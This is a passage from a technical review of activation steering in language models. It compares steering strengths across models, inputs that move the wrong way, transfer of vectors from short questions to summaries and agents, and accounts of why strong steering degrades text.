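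The formula gives a starting coefficient for repeating an experiment on another model. Suppose a coefficient of 2 works well with a vector of length 10 and activations of length 100, which is a relative strength of 0.2. If the second model's vector has a length of 30 and its activations a length of 900, the same relative strength requires a coefficient of 6.

Other recent papers use versions of the same measure. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the vector by a fraction of each token's activation length, so that long and short activations turn by about the same angle. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) divides the change in the activation by its original length. In its experiments switching Qwen 3.5 2B and Granite 4.1 8B from English to Chinese, the same coefficient produced very different relative changes across layers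 and models. Many settings that worked changed the activation only modestly, while larger changes more often came with unstable or degenerate text.

Relative strength predicts some of the damage from steering. Raj steered four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, towards and away from seven behaviours. Across the chosen settings, relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in the models' loss on Wikipedia text. Perplexity on this text rose by 6.6% on average, even though Raj had chosen the settings to limit the drop in accuracy on three other tests.

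Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated their fraction by dividing by the length of a contrast instead of an activation. A value of 0.55 means that steering moves the activation a little over half as far as a typical change of disease group does. This fraction has a clearer meaning for the trait in question, but it doesn't give the angle. In the Qwen model from "FearCaut-Qwen", a vector as long as the natural contrast has a relative strength of only about 0.14. Anyone comparing two papers therefore needs to know which length each paper used as the divisor.

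### Equal relative strength, different results

Liu measured the relative strength at which eight models collapsed. For each model, Liu took the directions of 24 randomly chosen neurons and added longer and longer vectors along them until the text became highly repetitive. The angles below follow from the right-triangle formula:

| Model | Average relative strength at collapse | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|
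| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 17° |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 54° |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 54° |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 55° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 56° |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 58° |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 59° |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 61° |

In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu found a neuron whose direction makes the model multiply two numbers joined by a plus sign, instead of adding them, once the relative strength reaches about 0.3. In Qwen3-4B, another neuron's direction switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. Liu puts the threshold for both of these harmless switches at about 17 degrees, which is also the angle at which Gemma's text collapsed. A relative strength just large enough to change one model's behaviour can therefore ruin another's output.

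Liu's explanation is that nearly all the length of a Gemma activation comes from one very large number. Suppose an activation has 2,560 numbers, one of them 1,000 and the rest 5 or −5. Its length is about 1,031, but without the large number it would be about 253. At a relative strength of 0.31, steering adds a vector of length about 320, which is more than the combined length of the small numbers. If most of the information about the text is in those small numbers, steering overwhelms it, even though the relative strength looks modest.

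To test this idea, Liu used the participation ratio, which estimates how many of a vector's numbers account for most of its length. The median was 1.1 in Gemma, while in the other models it ranged from 5.4 in Phi to 184 in Mistral. Across all eight models, those with a higher ratio tended to have a higher collapse threshold, but the correlation of 0.67 was not statistically significant. Phi, despite its low ratio, tolerated about as much steering as Qwen3-4B. The evidence for this explanation therefore comes mostly from one Gemma model.

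If the large number is nearly the same in every text, it cancels when researchers subtract one average activation from another. Scaling by the length of a contrast, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did, might then work better for Gemma than scaling by the length of the activation, but neither study tested this.

The same coefficient can also do much less in Gemma 2 and 3 if the steering code acts inside the layer instead of after it. In most of the models Liu tested, increasing a neuron's activity has the same effect as adding its direction to the residual stream. Gemma 2 and 3 normalise the layer's output before adding it to the stream, which limits how much one neuron can contribute. However far Liu increased a single neuron's activity in Gemma, the relative strength never went above about 0.19. Adding the vector directly to the residual stream has no such limit.

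The collapse thresholds are too high to serve as safe limits for ordinary steering vectors. Liu used the directions of random neurons, which may disturb a model less than a direction it uses to represent a trait. Liu's test for collapse also detects only heavy repetition, and text can become inaccurate or irrelevant long before it becomes that repetitive.

The same relative strength can also have different effects at different layers of one model. Raj added vectors with a relative strength of 0.2 at seven depths in each of the four models, steering one behaviour and measuring the others. The average change in the other behaviours' probabilities was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths.

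### Formality in Qwen and Llama

Models may also differ in how the effect changes as steering strength increases. In July 2026 the blogger bamdad compared formality vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Same recipe, different curves*. In Qwen, formality peaked at a relative strength of about 0.04 to 0.055, then fell as the text degenerated. In Llama, it kept rising as long as the text stayed coherent, up to a relative strength of 0.197. The most effective usable strength was therefore about 3.6 times as high in Llama as in Qwen.

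The two models also lost general ability at different rates. At a relative strength of 0.284, Qwen's accuracy fell to zero on both MMLU and a school mathematics test, while Llama's fell from 58% to 36% on MMLU and from 56% to 37% on the mathematics test.

This is one observation, based on a single formality vector per model and a crude score that counts formal and informal words. The blogger also tested Mistral 7B, but its formality vector was too unstable to show anything about the model.

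Subbiah and colleagues' results for 36 traits are better evidence that Qwen breaks down more easily than Llama under ordinary steering vectors, because when steering failed, the output was more often incoherent in Qwen than in Llama. These results don't confirm the shapes of the two formality curves.

Other comparisons don't show that Qwen is more fragile. Liu's three smaller Qwen models and Qwen3-4B collapsed at about the same relative strength as Llama. Raj looked for settings that changed a behaviour without lowering accuracy by more than 3 percentage points on any of three general tests, then checked them on new questions. Raj tried 14 combinations of behaviour and direction in each model. Qwen2.5 7B had the most that passed, with 12, and Mistral 7B had the fewest, with 8. Raj mostly scored multiple-choice answers, which can't show whether a model's longer texts have become incoherent.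 When Raj had the models write full answers, only Llama 3.1 produced any that failed to stop.

### Comparisons across many models

Models vary partly because steering works best at different depths in each. Raj tested every layer for each behaviour and chose one. The chosen layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5. Someone who copied both the layer and the relative strength from Llama to Qwen would therefore steer at the wrong depth.

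*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tested whether a vector could replace worked examples in the prompt, using methods related to ordinary steering vectors. The 11 tasks included giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital and translating.

One method adds a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads worked examples. The other uses a task vector, which replaces the activation at one layer with an activation from a prompt that contains examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy each model achieved when given five examples. For both methods, they tried every layer and used the best one:

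| Method | Combinations of model and task that reached at least half of that accuracy | That reached at least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, coefficient of 1 | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The tuned function vectors were tested with coefficients from 0.5 to 64 and up to 1,024 attention heads. Some models did better with low coefficients and others with high ones. Choosing a suitable coefficient for each model therefore accounts for part of the improvement from 20% to 52%, and choosing the attention heads also contributed.

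The task vector results show that units are only part of the problem. This method replaces the activation instead of adding to it, so it has no coefficient. The replacement comes from the same model and therefore has a normal length. Even so, the method reached 90% of the comparison accuracy in only about a third of cases. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, context length and other design features, but found no clear pattern that explained the results, apart from some unusual behaviour in Gemma 2 9B. They did not test vectors made by comparing texts with and without a trait, so their percentages don't apply to steering for formality or sentiment.

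### Does size matter?

The same coefficient can push some models harder than others, so comparing models by raw coefficient can give a misleading picture of how steering changes with model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models towards concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. With the same coefficient and the vector added at the same relative depth, the effect rose steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the vector relative to the activation varied between 0.12 and 0.27, so the experiment pushed some models more than twice as hard as others, with no consistent relationship to size.

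Wu and colleagues then expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length and used some of the concepts to choose the layer and strength for each model. They tested these choices on the remaining concepts, measuring, for example, how strongly steering towards Paris favoured words about Paris over words about Tokyo. Steering worked at every model size. They found no significant trend in effectiveness as models grew, though their estimate was compatible with a moderate increase.

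The false trend depended on using the raw coefficient, measuring only the probability of the first token, and fixing the layer and coefficient. Correcting any one of these three choices removed it. Using relative strength alone did not make the results consistent across models. When Wu and colleagues steered every model at a relative strength of 1 and two-thirds of its depth, the share of concepts that passed their checks was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. When they chose the layer and strength separately for each model, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The second test used more concepts, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

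The differences between families remained after this tuning. Among models of similar size, the average effect on the log-probability difference was 7.0 in Ministral 8B, 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13.2 in Qwen3-8B and 21.0 in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma responded most strongly, even though Liu found a smaller, newer Gemma model to be the most fragile. A model that collapses early can still be easy to steer if the effect appears before the damage does. Some of the gap may come from training, since the Qwen model had no instruction tuning and the other three did.

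Wu and colleagues also found significant effects in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B. They cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that steering became less effective in larger Llama 2 models, and note that using raw coefficients can make effectiveness falsely appear to fall with model size as easily as to rise. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters, but results varied more in smaller models. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, larger models tolerated higher coefficients, but these were raw coefficients, so longer activations could account for some of that tolerance.

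## Why one vector works on some prompts and fails on others

A steering vector can raise the average probability of a behaviour while lowering it on a third of the prompts. A vector tuned on short questions can also have a much weaker or stronger effect when the model writes an email. Much of this variation is still unexplained, but part of it comes from the format of the answers, and part seems to arise because the examples used to compute the vector give different directions.

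### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure steering question by question. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one trait or opinion, such as a preference for immediate rewards or a willingness to accept new goals. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and calculated the slope of the log-odds against the coefficient for each question and for each set. A question with a negative slope is an anti-steerable input, because steering towards the trait makes the answer with that trait less likely.

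Every set had a wide range of slopes, some negative. In several sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, about what would be expected from a vector unrelated to the trait. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain this, because when Tan and colleagues retested every layer on the sets where steering worked worst, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

Steering may lower the log-odds on an anti-steerable input by too little to change the model's answer. The shares therefore measure how often steering pushes the model in the wrong direction, including when its answer stays the same.

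Tan and colleagues traced some of the variation to the answer format. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the answer with the trait, and also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of B over A regardless of the question. The log-odds of the trait answer then rise by 2.5 when that answer is B and fall by 0.5 when it is A. If B is the trait answer on half of the questions, the average gain is 1, but the other half are anti-steerable, meaning the vector makes the trait answer less likely.

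Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect could depend on the answer format. For willingness to accept a neutral new goal, steering worked better when the answer showing the trait was B, but for one set of questions about the model's awareness of itself, it worked better when that answer was A. On yes/no questions, steering usually worked better when "Yes" showed the trait. These biases appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the examples used to build each vector. Balancing evens out what goes into the average, but later layers can still respond to the vector more strongly with one answer format than with another. Format explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions in some sets, but in others most of the variation had no known cause.

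*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the study of steered summaries, confirmed the basic finding on 36 of these sets in Llama 2 7B Chat. At a coefficient of 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share in individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%.

Stronger steering does not solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths, although this count included prompts that barely moved. A coefficient of 8 almost always shifted the log-odds, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. The paper also tested vectors on behaviours they were not made for. For six of the seven behaviours, the vector that most often pushed in the right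 direction was made for a different one. Some of these vectors may therefore act more on something the tests share, such as the answer format, than on the behaviour itself.

Which behaviours steer well depends less on the model than one might expect. Tan and colleagues ranked the 40 sets by slope in each of two models, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Two models can agree on which behaviours are easiest to steer while one responds much more strongly to all of them, so this result need not conflict with Da Silva and colleagues' finding that many of their 36 models did not improve at all. Da Silva and colleagues also tested different steering methods.

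### Examples that disagree on a direction

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the examples used to compute each vector. Each example is one question with two answers, and the steering vector is the average difference between the two answers' activations across all examples. This average represents the individual differences well if they all point in roughly the same direction, but it may not represent any of them well if they point in many directions.

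Cosine similarity measures this agreement. It is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Suppose the trait contributes (1, 0) to every difference, and the answer letter contributes (0, 2) when B shows the trait and (0, −2) when A does. The differences are then (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their average, the steering vector, is (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the steering vector, an angle of about 63 degrees. Each difference has a length of 2.24, but the steering vector has a length of only 1 because the answer-letter contributions cancel in the average.

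Across the 36 sets, those with higher average similarity tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the paper, also compared the lengths of the individual differences with the length of the steering vector. The differences were about twice as long as the vector in the sets that steered best and more than four times as long in the worst sets. If the length of a difference is unrelated to its direction, these ratios imply average similarities of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

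The groups also differed greatly in reliability. In the six sets that steered best, 9.5% to 22.5% of questions were anti-steerable, depending on the kind of prompt used to make the vector. In the six that steered worst, about half of the questions were anti-steerable, and the average effect was negative with some kinds of prompt.

A related measure is how well the vector separates examples with the trait from examples without it. Braun and colleagues projected each activation onto the line through the two averages, which turns it into a single number, and calculated

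d′ = distance between the two averages ÷ typical spread within each group

The spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. If the averages are 10 apart and the spread is 2, d′ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 20 instead, d′ is 0.5, and with bell-shaped groups, a random example without the trait would score higher than one with it about 36% of the time. Higher d′ also had statistically significant correlations with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

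In Braun's interpretation, steering works when an activation's position along the vector indicates whether the trait is present. If examples with and without the trait overlap along the vector, the same position can mean either, so moving an activation along it has no consistent effect. On this view, the bias towards A or "Yes" is one case of a more general problem, which is that the examples differ in more than the trait.

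Vector length may explain part of the correlation with effect size. Disagreement between examples makes the steering vector shorter, and Braun and colleagues mostly used a coefficient of 1, so behaviours with more disagreement got a weaker push. This doesn't explain the anti-steerable questions, because a weaker push in the same direction should normally weaken the effect, not reverse it.

More examples of the same kind would not help much either. In the thesis, vectors computed from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors computed from 500 in most sets. Braun used 250. The vectors that worked poorly were mostly stable, so the problem was not random noise from having too few examples.

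Changing the prompts used to make the vectors did not make steering more reliable on average. Braun and colleagues made vectors in seven ways, for example by adding an instruction to show the behaviour or by including five sample answers. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No method was clearly best, and each steered the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. The thesis concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training examples can't remove it.

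The thesis also found, however, that the seven kinds of vector mostly agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer but agreed much less on which questions were. Across questions, results for the vectors from the five sample answers were even negatively correlated with results for many of the other kinds. A question that resists one vector for a behaviour may therefore respond to another, so being anti-steerable is not a fixed property of the question.

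All of this evidence comes from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions, and Braun acknowledges that the correlations don't establish a cause. Agreement between examples, clean separation and reliable steering could all result from the model representing a behaviour consistently.

### Separation without control

Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. The apparent contradiction may arise because they measured separation as the difference between averages, without dividing it by the spread. In the example above, both behaviours have a difference of 10, but one has a d′ of 5 and the other a d′ of 0.5. They also describe what they averaged inconsistently, as activations in one place and as the examples' trait scores in another.

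Another experiment suggests that the size of the difference between the averages is a poor guide to how well steering will work. Adding more examples shrank the difference but improved steering. Random variation in a small sample makes the difference larger without adding information about the trait.

Still, the missing spread is probably only part of the explanation. In Braun's data, the behaviours that steered best also had longer steering vectors, so the plain difference would probably have predicted success there too. Bas and Novak also compared very different behaviours, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie, and had a judge score free text.

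*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows how much such a mixture can matter. Like Jumle, Billa used a model's final step to get token scores from earlier layers, and counted how often the correct answer scored highest. Across 24 concepts, each tested with two possible answers and the same style of prompt, this count predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Across tasks with different formats, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

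The effect of steering varied widely between concepts. In Llama 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by up to 0.77, while for concepts related to odd and even numbers the change was usually below 0.01. The method covers only single-token answers, so it can't be used to predict whether a formality vector will work. It also measures how closely a concept is tied to particular output words, whereas d′ measures whether the model's activations distinguish two groups of examples.

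A vector can separate examples cleanly and still steer the model the wrong way. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, steered the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of the vectors pointed towards the examples with a trait and separated them very well from those without it, yet adding these vectors consistently weakened the trait, and subtracting them strengthened it.

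To find these inverted vectors, Torop and colleagues looked at later heads that also separated the examples well. They scored each later head's output by how far it lay along that head's own vector, then measured

response = average change in the score under steering ÷ normal spread of the score

Steering with ordinary vectors raised the scores in later heads, as if the trait were present, but steering with inverted vectors lowered them. Torop and colleagues treat the lower scores as a sign that a vector is inverted, not as the cause. Researchers can use this sign to identify which vectors to flip before the model has written anything. In 27 of 30 experiments, flipping them improved the method that Li and colleagues had used for truthfulness, by between 0.9% and 138%. Inverted vectors might also help explain why that method works in some models and not in others.

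Reversing a vector's sign does not solve the problem that Tan and colleagues found. It corrects a vector that has the wrong sign for the behaviour as a whole, but if 40% of inputs are anti-steerable, reversing the vector would raise that share to 60%. The two results also concern different parts of the model, since Tan and Braun steered the residual stream. Together they suggest that separation along a vector shows where the model stores information about a trait, but not how later layers use it.

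### From short questions to summaries and emails

People rarely use a vector on the same kind of prompt they made it from. Tan and colleagues tested a modest change in the prompt by adding an instruction to the user's message or to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour being steered, for example by telling the model that it believed humans were watching it. They made the vectors from prompts that had either no such instruction or the opposite one.

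Behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, steering had a smaller effect on the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though this relation was weak. This is inconvenient because people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

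Subbiah and colleagues tested a larger change with their 36 writing preferences. They tuned each vector on short questions, such as how to improve public speaking. They then applied the vectors while the models summarised 125 texts, including news articles and film reviews, and wrote emails based on another 100 texts.

The strength of the steering effect changed a lot for many traits. In both Qwen and Llama, it became much weaker for second-person narration and header use, and much stronger for tweet style, which had been among the ten least effective traits on short questions. Tweet style may have suited the new task better because a tweet is already a kind of summary.

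More traits weakened in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that adding a style to summaries is less natural for the models because summaries are normally impersonal. The comparison can't confirm this, because the difference may come from the traits rather than the task. The benchmark assigns rhyme, screenplay and podcast style to summaries, and formal tone and short sentences to emails.

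The two settings also used different judges. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers to short questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A trait's score could therefore rise or fall because the judges rated it differently. Some decline was also likely on any new prompts, because Subbiah and colleagues had chosen the layer and coefficient that did best on the short questions, and their first search used only five questions at a time. This selection can't explain why tweet style improved. The experiment is good evidence that success on short questions doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how much any one trait declined.

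### From chat to agents

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering language models in ordinary chat with steering them as agents, which call tools, read the results and continue over many steps. The agents followed format instructions and used dummy tools that returned fixed results. Pinto steered one safety-related behaviour, increasing it in some tests and reducing it in others, with about 200 requests per test.

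Instead of choosing one coefficient, Pinto tested a range of them in both settings and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. The midpoint of the curve is the coefficient that produces half of the full effect:

| Model | Steering towards | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | more of the behaviour | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | more | 17.8 | 17.5 | not clear |
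| OLMo 2 7B | less | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | more | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | more | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | less | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% |

The units differ between models, so only the percentages are comparable. Llama needed stronger steering as an agent than in chat, while OLMo, Gemma and the larger Qwen model needed weaker steering. Llama's increase is the least certain of these changes, because it was no longer statistically clear when Pinto left out the highest coefficients. In the models that needed less, a coefficient that seems mild in chat can be strong in an agent. In Gemma, for example, the coefficient that produced half the effect in chat was well above the one that did so in the agent.

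A comparison at a single coefficient can miss this or reverse it. Researchers have often summarised the move to a new setting as the ratio of the effect there to the effect in the old setting. In Llama, this ratio was as low as 0.07 at one coefficient and reached 1.11 at the highest coefficient. In Qwen2.5 7B, when Pinto steered towards more of the behaviour, the ratio ranged from 10.05 down to 0.84. In all five tests that Pinto analysed this way, steering looked stronger in the agent at one coefficient and weaker at another.

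A vector's measured effect can differ between prompts because the behaviour is more common on some of them before steering. Suppose 10% of chat replies and 30% of agent replies show a behaviour without steering. A moderate coefficient raises these shares to 20% and 70%, gains of 10 and 40 points, so steering looks four times as strong in the agent. A large coefficient raises both to 100%, gains of 90 and 70 points, so steering looks weaker in the agent.

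Very strong steering can also distort the fitted midpoint. In a second test on OLMo, the agent showed the behaviour almost every time at a coefficient of 30, but not at all at 43, because its text had collapsed. The agent passed the halfway mark at a lower coefficient than the chat model, but the fitted curve put its midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat. That would have been by far the largest increase in any of the tests. Pinto excluded this test, along with one on a sixth model, Starling 7B.

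It is not clear why the midpoints move. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory allows for it, since the best strength depends on the context, but does not predict the direction for a particular model. Pinto found that the pattern was not explained by differences between the two settings in the length of activations (which would change the vector's relative strength), in how often the behaviour occurred without steering, or in how much of the vector's effect reached the final layer. Pinto also specified a method for predicting the shift, but it failed on new data. For now, anyone who chooses a coefficient in chat has to test several strengths again in the agent.

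## What happens when activations leave their normal range

The usual explanation for why strong steering ruins text is that it produces activations the later layers were never trained to handle. Experiments with weekdays, months and other ordered concepts support this explanation. The evidence is weaker for traits such as formality, because a large vector can also damage the text by overwhelming the information from the prompt, and this simpler explanation predicts nearly the same results.

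### How to measure an unusual activation

The simplest check compares a steered activation's length and direction with the variation among ordinary activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) made this comparison for its interventions in Gemma 3. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals. Among pairs of ordinary activations from the same position, the middle 90% of ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11, so the lengths were normal. The cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.99, but ordinary pairs mostly scored above 0.997, so this doesn't show that every direction was normal. Cosine similarity is also poor at telling activations apart in Gemma. Liu found that one very large number makes up most of an activation's length in a smaller Gemma 3 model, and when that happens, almost any two activations have a high cosine similarity.

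A second measure is distance from the mean, scaled by the usual spread. Suppose ordinary activations average (10, 0), with a spread of 5 in the first number and 0.5 in the second. The activations (15, 0) and (10, 5) are both 5 away from the mean, but (15, 0) is one spread away and (10, 5) is ten spreads away. When the numbers vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is calculated the same way, but along directions in which they vary independently. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this measure and sets the limit at the distance that 95% of ordinary activations stay below.

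Scaled distance fails when ordinary activations surround an empty space. If the activations for the seven weekdays lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre. An activation there has a scaled distance of zero, although no weekday produces it. A model trained on many activations can learn such shapes and estimate how likely a new activation is. Luo, Feng and colleagues trained one in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026). They suggest using its error on an activation as a warning sign, but leave that for future work.

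If being in distribution means exactly matching an activation from a real prompt, practically every steered activation is out of distribution. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation has zero probability of such a match. Possible prompts produce a countable set of points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point almost never produces another. The proof covers both difference-of-means and random vectors, but ignores numerical rounding in real computers. Because it applies to tiny coefficients as well as huge ones, it can't explain why only the huge ones ruin the text. An explanation would have to consider how far steered activations are from ordinary ones, which the theorem doesn't address.

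### Why unusual activations could cause trouble

Training adjusts the later layers using only activations that arise from text. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, x − 20), where x runs from −5 to 5 on all ordinary text. The unit always outputs 0 during training, so training doesn't shape the effect that a nonzero output would have. If steering raises x to 30, the unit outputs 10 and changes the prediction in an arbitrary way. Braun lists this as one hypothesis for why steering lowers text quality.

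*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways. Steering can activate them even when it appears to succeed, so a model might write cheerfully through a mechanism it never uses for unsteered cheerful text. An unusual activation can be harmless if it differs from ordinary ones only in directions that don't affect later layers. The paper offers no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. This is hard partly because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

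Trained models also tolerate small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved activations just after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output barely changed within certain regions of activation space, then changed quickly at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper with more training and in larger models. These regions may be another reason why a small steering coefficient can seem to do nothing.

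### Preference, utility and the activation manifold

Xu and colleagues based a mathematical account on the idea that ordinary activations mostly lie in or near a small part of activation space, called the activation manifold. They steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions about psychopathy or power seeking, and on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They also tested two kinds of fine-tuning, multiplying the weight changes by a coefficient.

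Their separate log-odds for preference and utility rest on the assumption that the probability of an answer is the model's utility multiplied by its preference for that answer. In the earlier restaurant example, the favourable review has a probability of 0.03, which is a utility of 0.04 multiplied by a preference of 0.75.

As the coefficient moved away from zero, the preference log-odds typically changed roughly linearly, then curved, then flattened. Utility was usually highest near zero, then fell and levelled off. In some cases a small coefficient raised utility, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the unsteered activation was not exactly on the manifold.

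To explain these curves, they assume that every activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how reliably the later layers can process it and which falls with distance from the manifold. They model the average validity at coefficient α as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the coefficient at which the activation reaches the manifold, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Negative coefficients have their own values of all three. The two log-odds are then

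preference log-odds = (sα + c) · D(α) + b

utility log-odds = u · D(α) + d

where s is the effect of each unit of coefficient, c and u depend on the unsteered activation, and b and d are constants. Steering changes preference directly through sα, but changes utility only by lowering validity.

For example, let α₀ = 0, L = 16, p = ½, s = 2, c = b = 0, u = 5 and d = −8:

| Coefficient | Validity | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
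|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.9 | −3.1 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 3.6 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | −4.5 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 7.2 | −5.8 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 7.8 | −6.8 |

Preference rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens just below 8, while utility keeps falling.

The formulas fit the measurements closely. Xu and colleagues report R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a curve that does no better than the average of the data, and negative for one that does worse. They also fitted the curves on one set of questions and used them, unchanged, to predict the results on another. These are the averages over the three datasets for steering vectors:

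| Vector and model | Preference, same questions | Preference, new questions | Utility, same questions | Utility, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, Gemma | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Difference of means, Qwen | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Two trained vectors, Gemma | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two trained vectors, Qwen | 0.96 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

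The 0.53 includes −0.14 for psychopathy. With fine-tuned weights, predictions for new questions were sometimes far worse, with an R² as low as −12. The general shape of the curves therefore carries over to new questions better than the exact values do, especially for preference.

A close fit doesn't show that the manifold explains the curves. The formula for preference has up to nine adjustable numbers, and at large coefficients it can keep rising, level off or fall, depending on whether p is below, equal to or above ½. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure any activation's distance from the manifold, but inferred validity from the same log-odds that validity is supposed to explain. Their derivation uses one validity function for preference and another for utility. A stricter test would be whether one function fits both, as it should if validity is a single property of the activation.

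### Drowning out the prompt

Normalisation alone can produce the same formulas. Suppose the later layers work properly on any activation, and that preference and utility are simple linear readings of the normalised activation, as Xu and colleagues also assume apart from the validity term. If the steering vector v is at right angles to the activation h, then

length of (h + αv) = length of h × √(1 + α² / L), where √L = length of h ÷ length of v

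Normalisation divides by this length, which turns a reading of sα + c into (sα + c) · (1 + α²/L)^(−½). This is Xu and colleagues' formula with α₀ = 0 and p = ½. The formula for utility follows in the same way. The table of coefficients above therefore also describes a model with no manifold and no malfunctioning layers, in which the steering vector is a quarter as long as the activation.

On this account, steered text gets worse because the prompt has less influence on it. After normalisation, the original activation contributes 71% of its usual amount at a relative strength of 1, 45% at 2 and 20% at 5. As the strength increases further, the output approaches a limit where it no longer depends on the prompt.

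Researchers could test the simple version of this explanation by checking whether the fitted curves have p close to ½ and √L close to the ratio of the two lengths. A mismatch would count against the simple version but would not prove that the manifold explains the damage, because a real network has many non-linear layers after the steered one. A better test would vary how unusual the activations are while removing the same amount of the prompt.

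### Steering along a curve

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along the path that ordinary activations follow. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. They recorded activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and found that the activations lay along a curve. Simple classifiers trained to tell neighbouring means apart worked only on nearby parts of the curve, so no single direction represented a higher mean along its whole length.

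The researchers then steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. The output should have passed through a mean of 500 with the standard deviation still at 100. Steering in a straight line reached a mean of 500 but with a much wider spread, while following a smooth curve through the average activations kept the spread close to 100. A straight line based on the classifiers also widened the spread, and a curve based on them kept it steady only between means of about 300 and 500.

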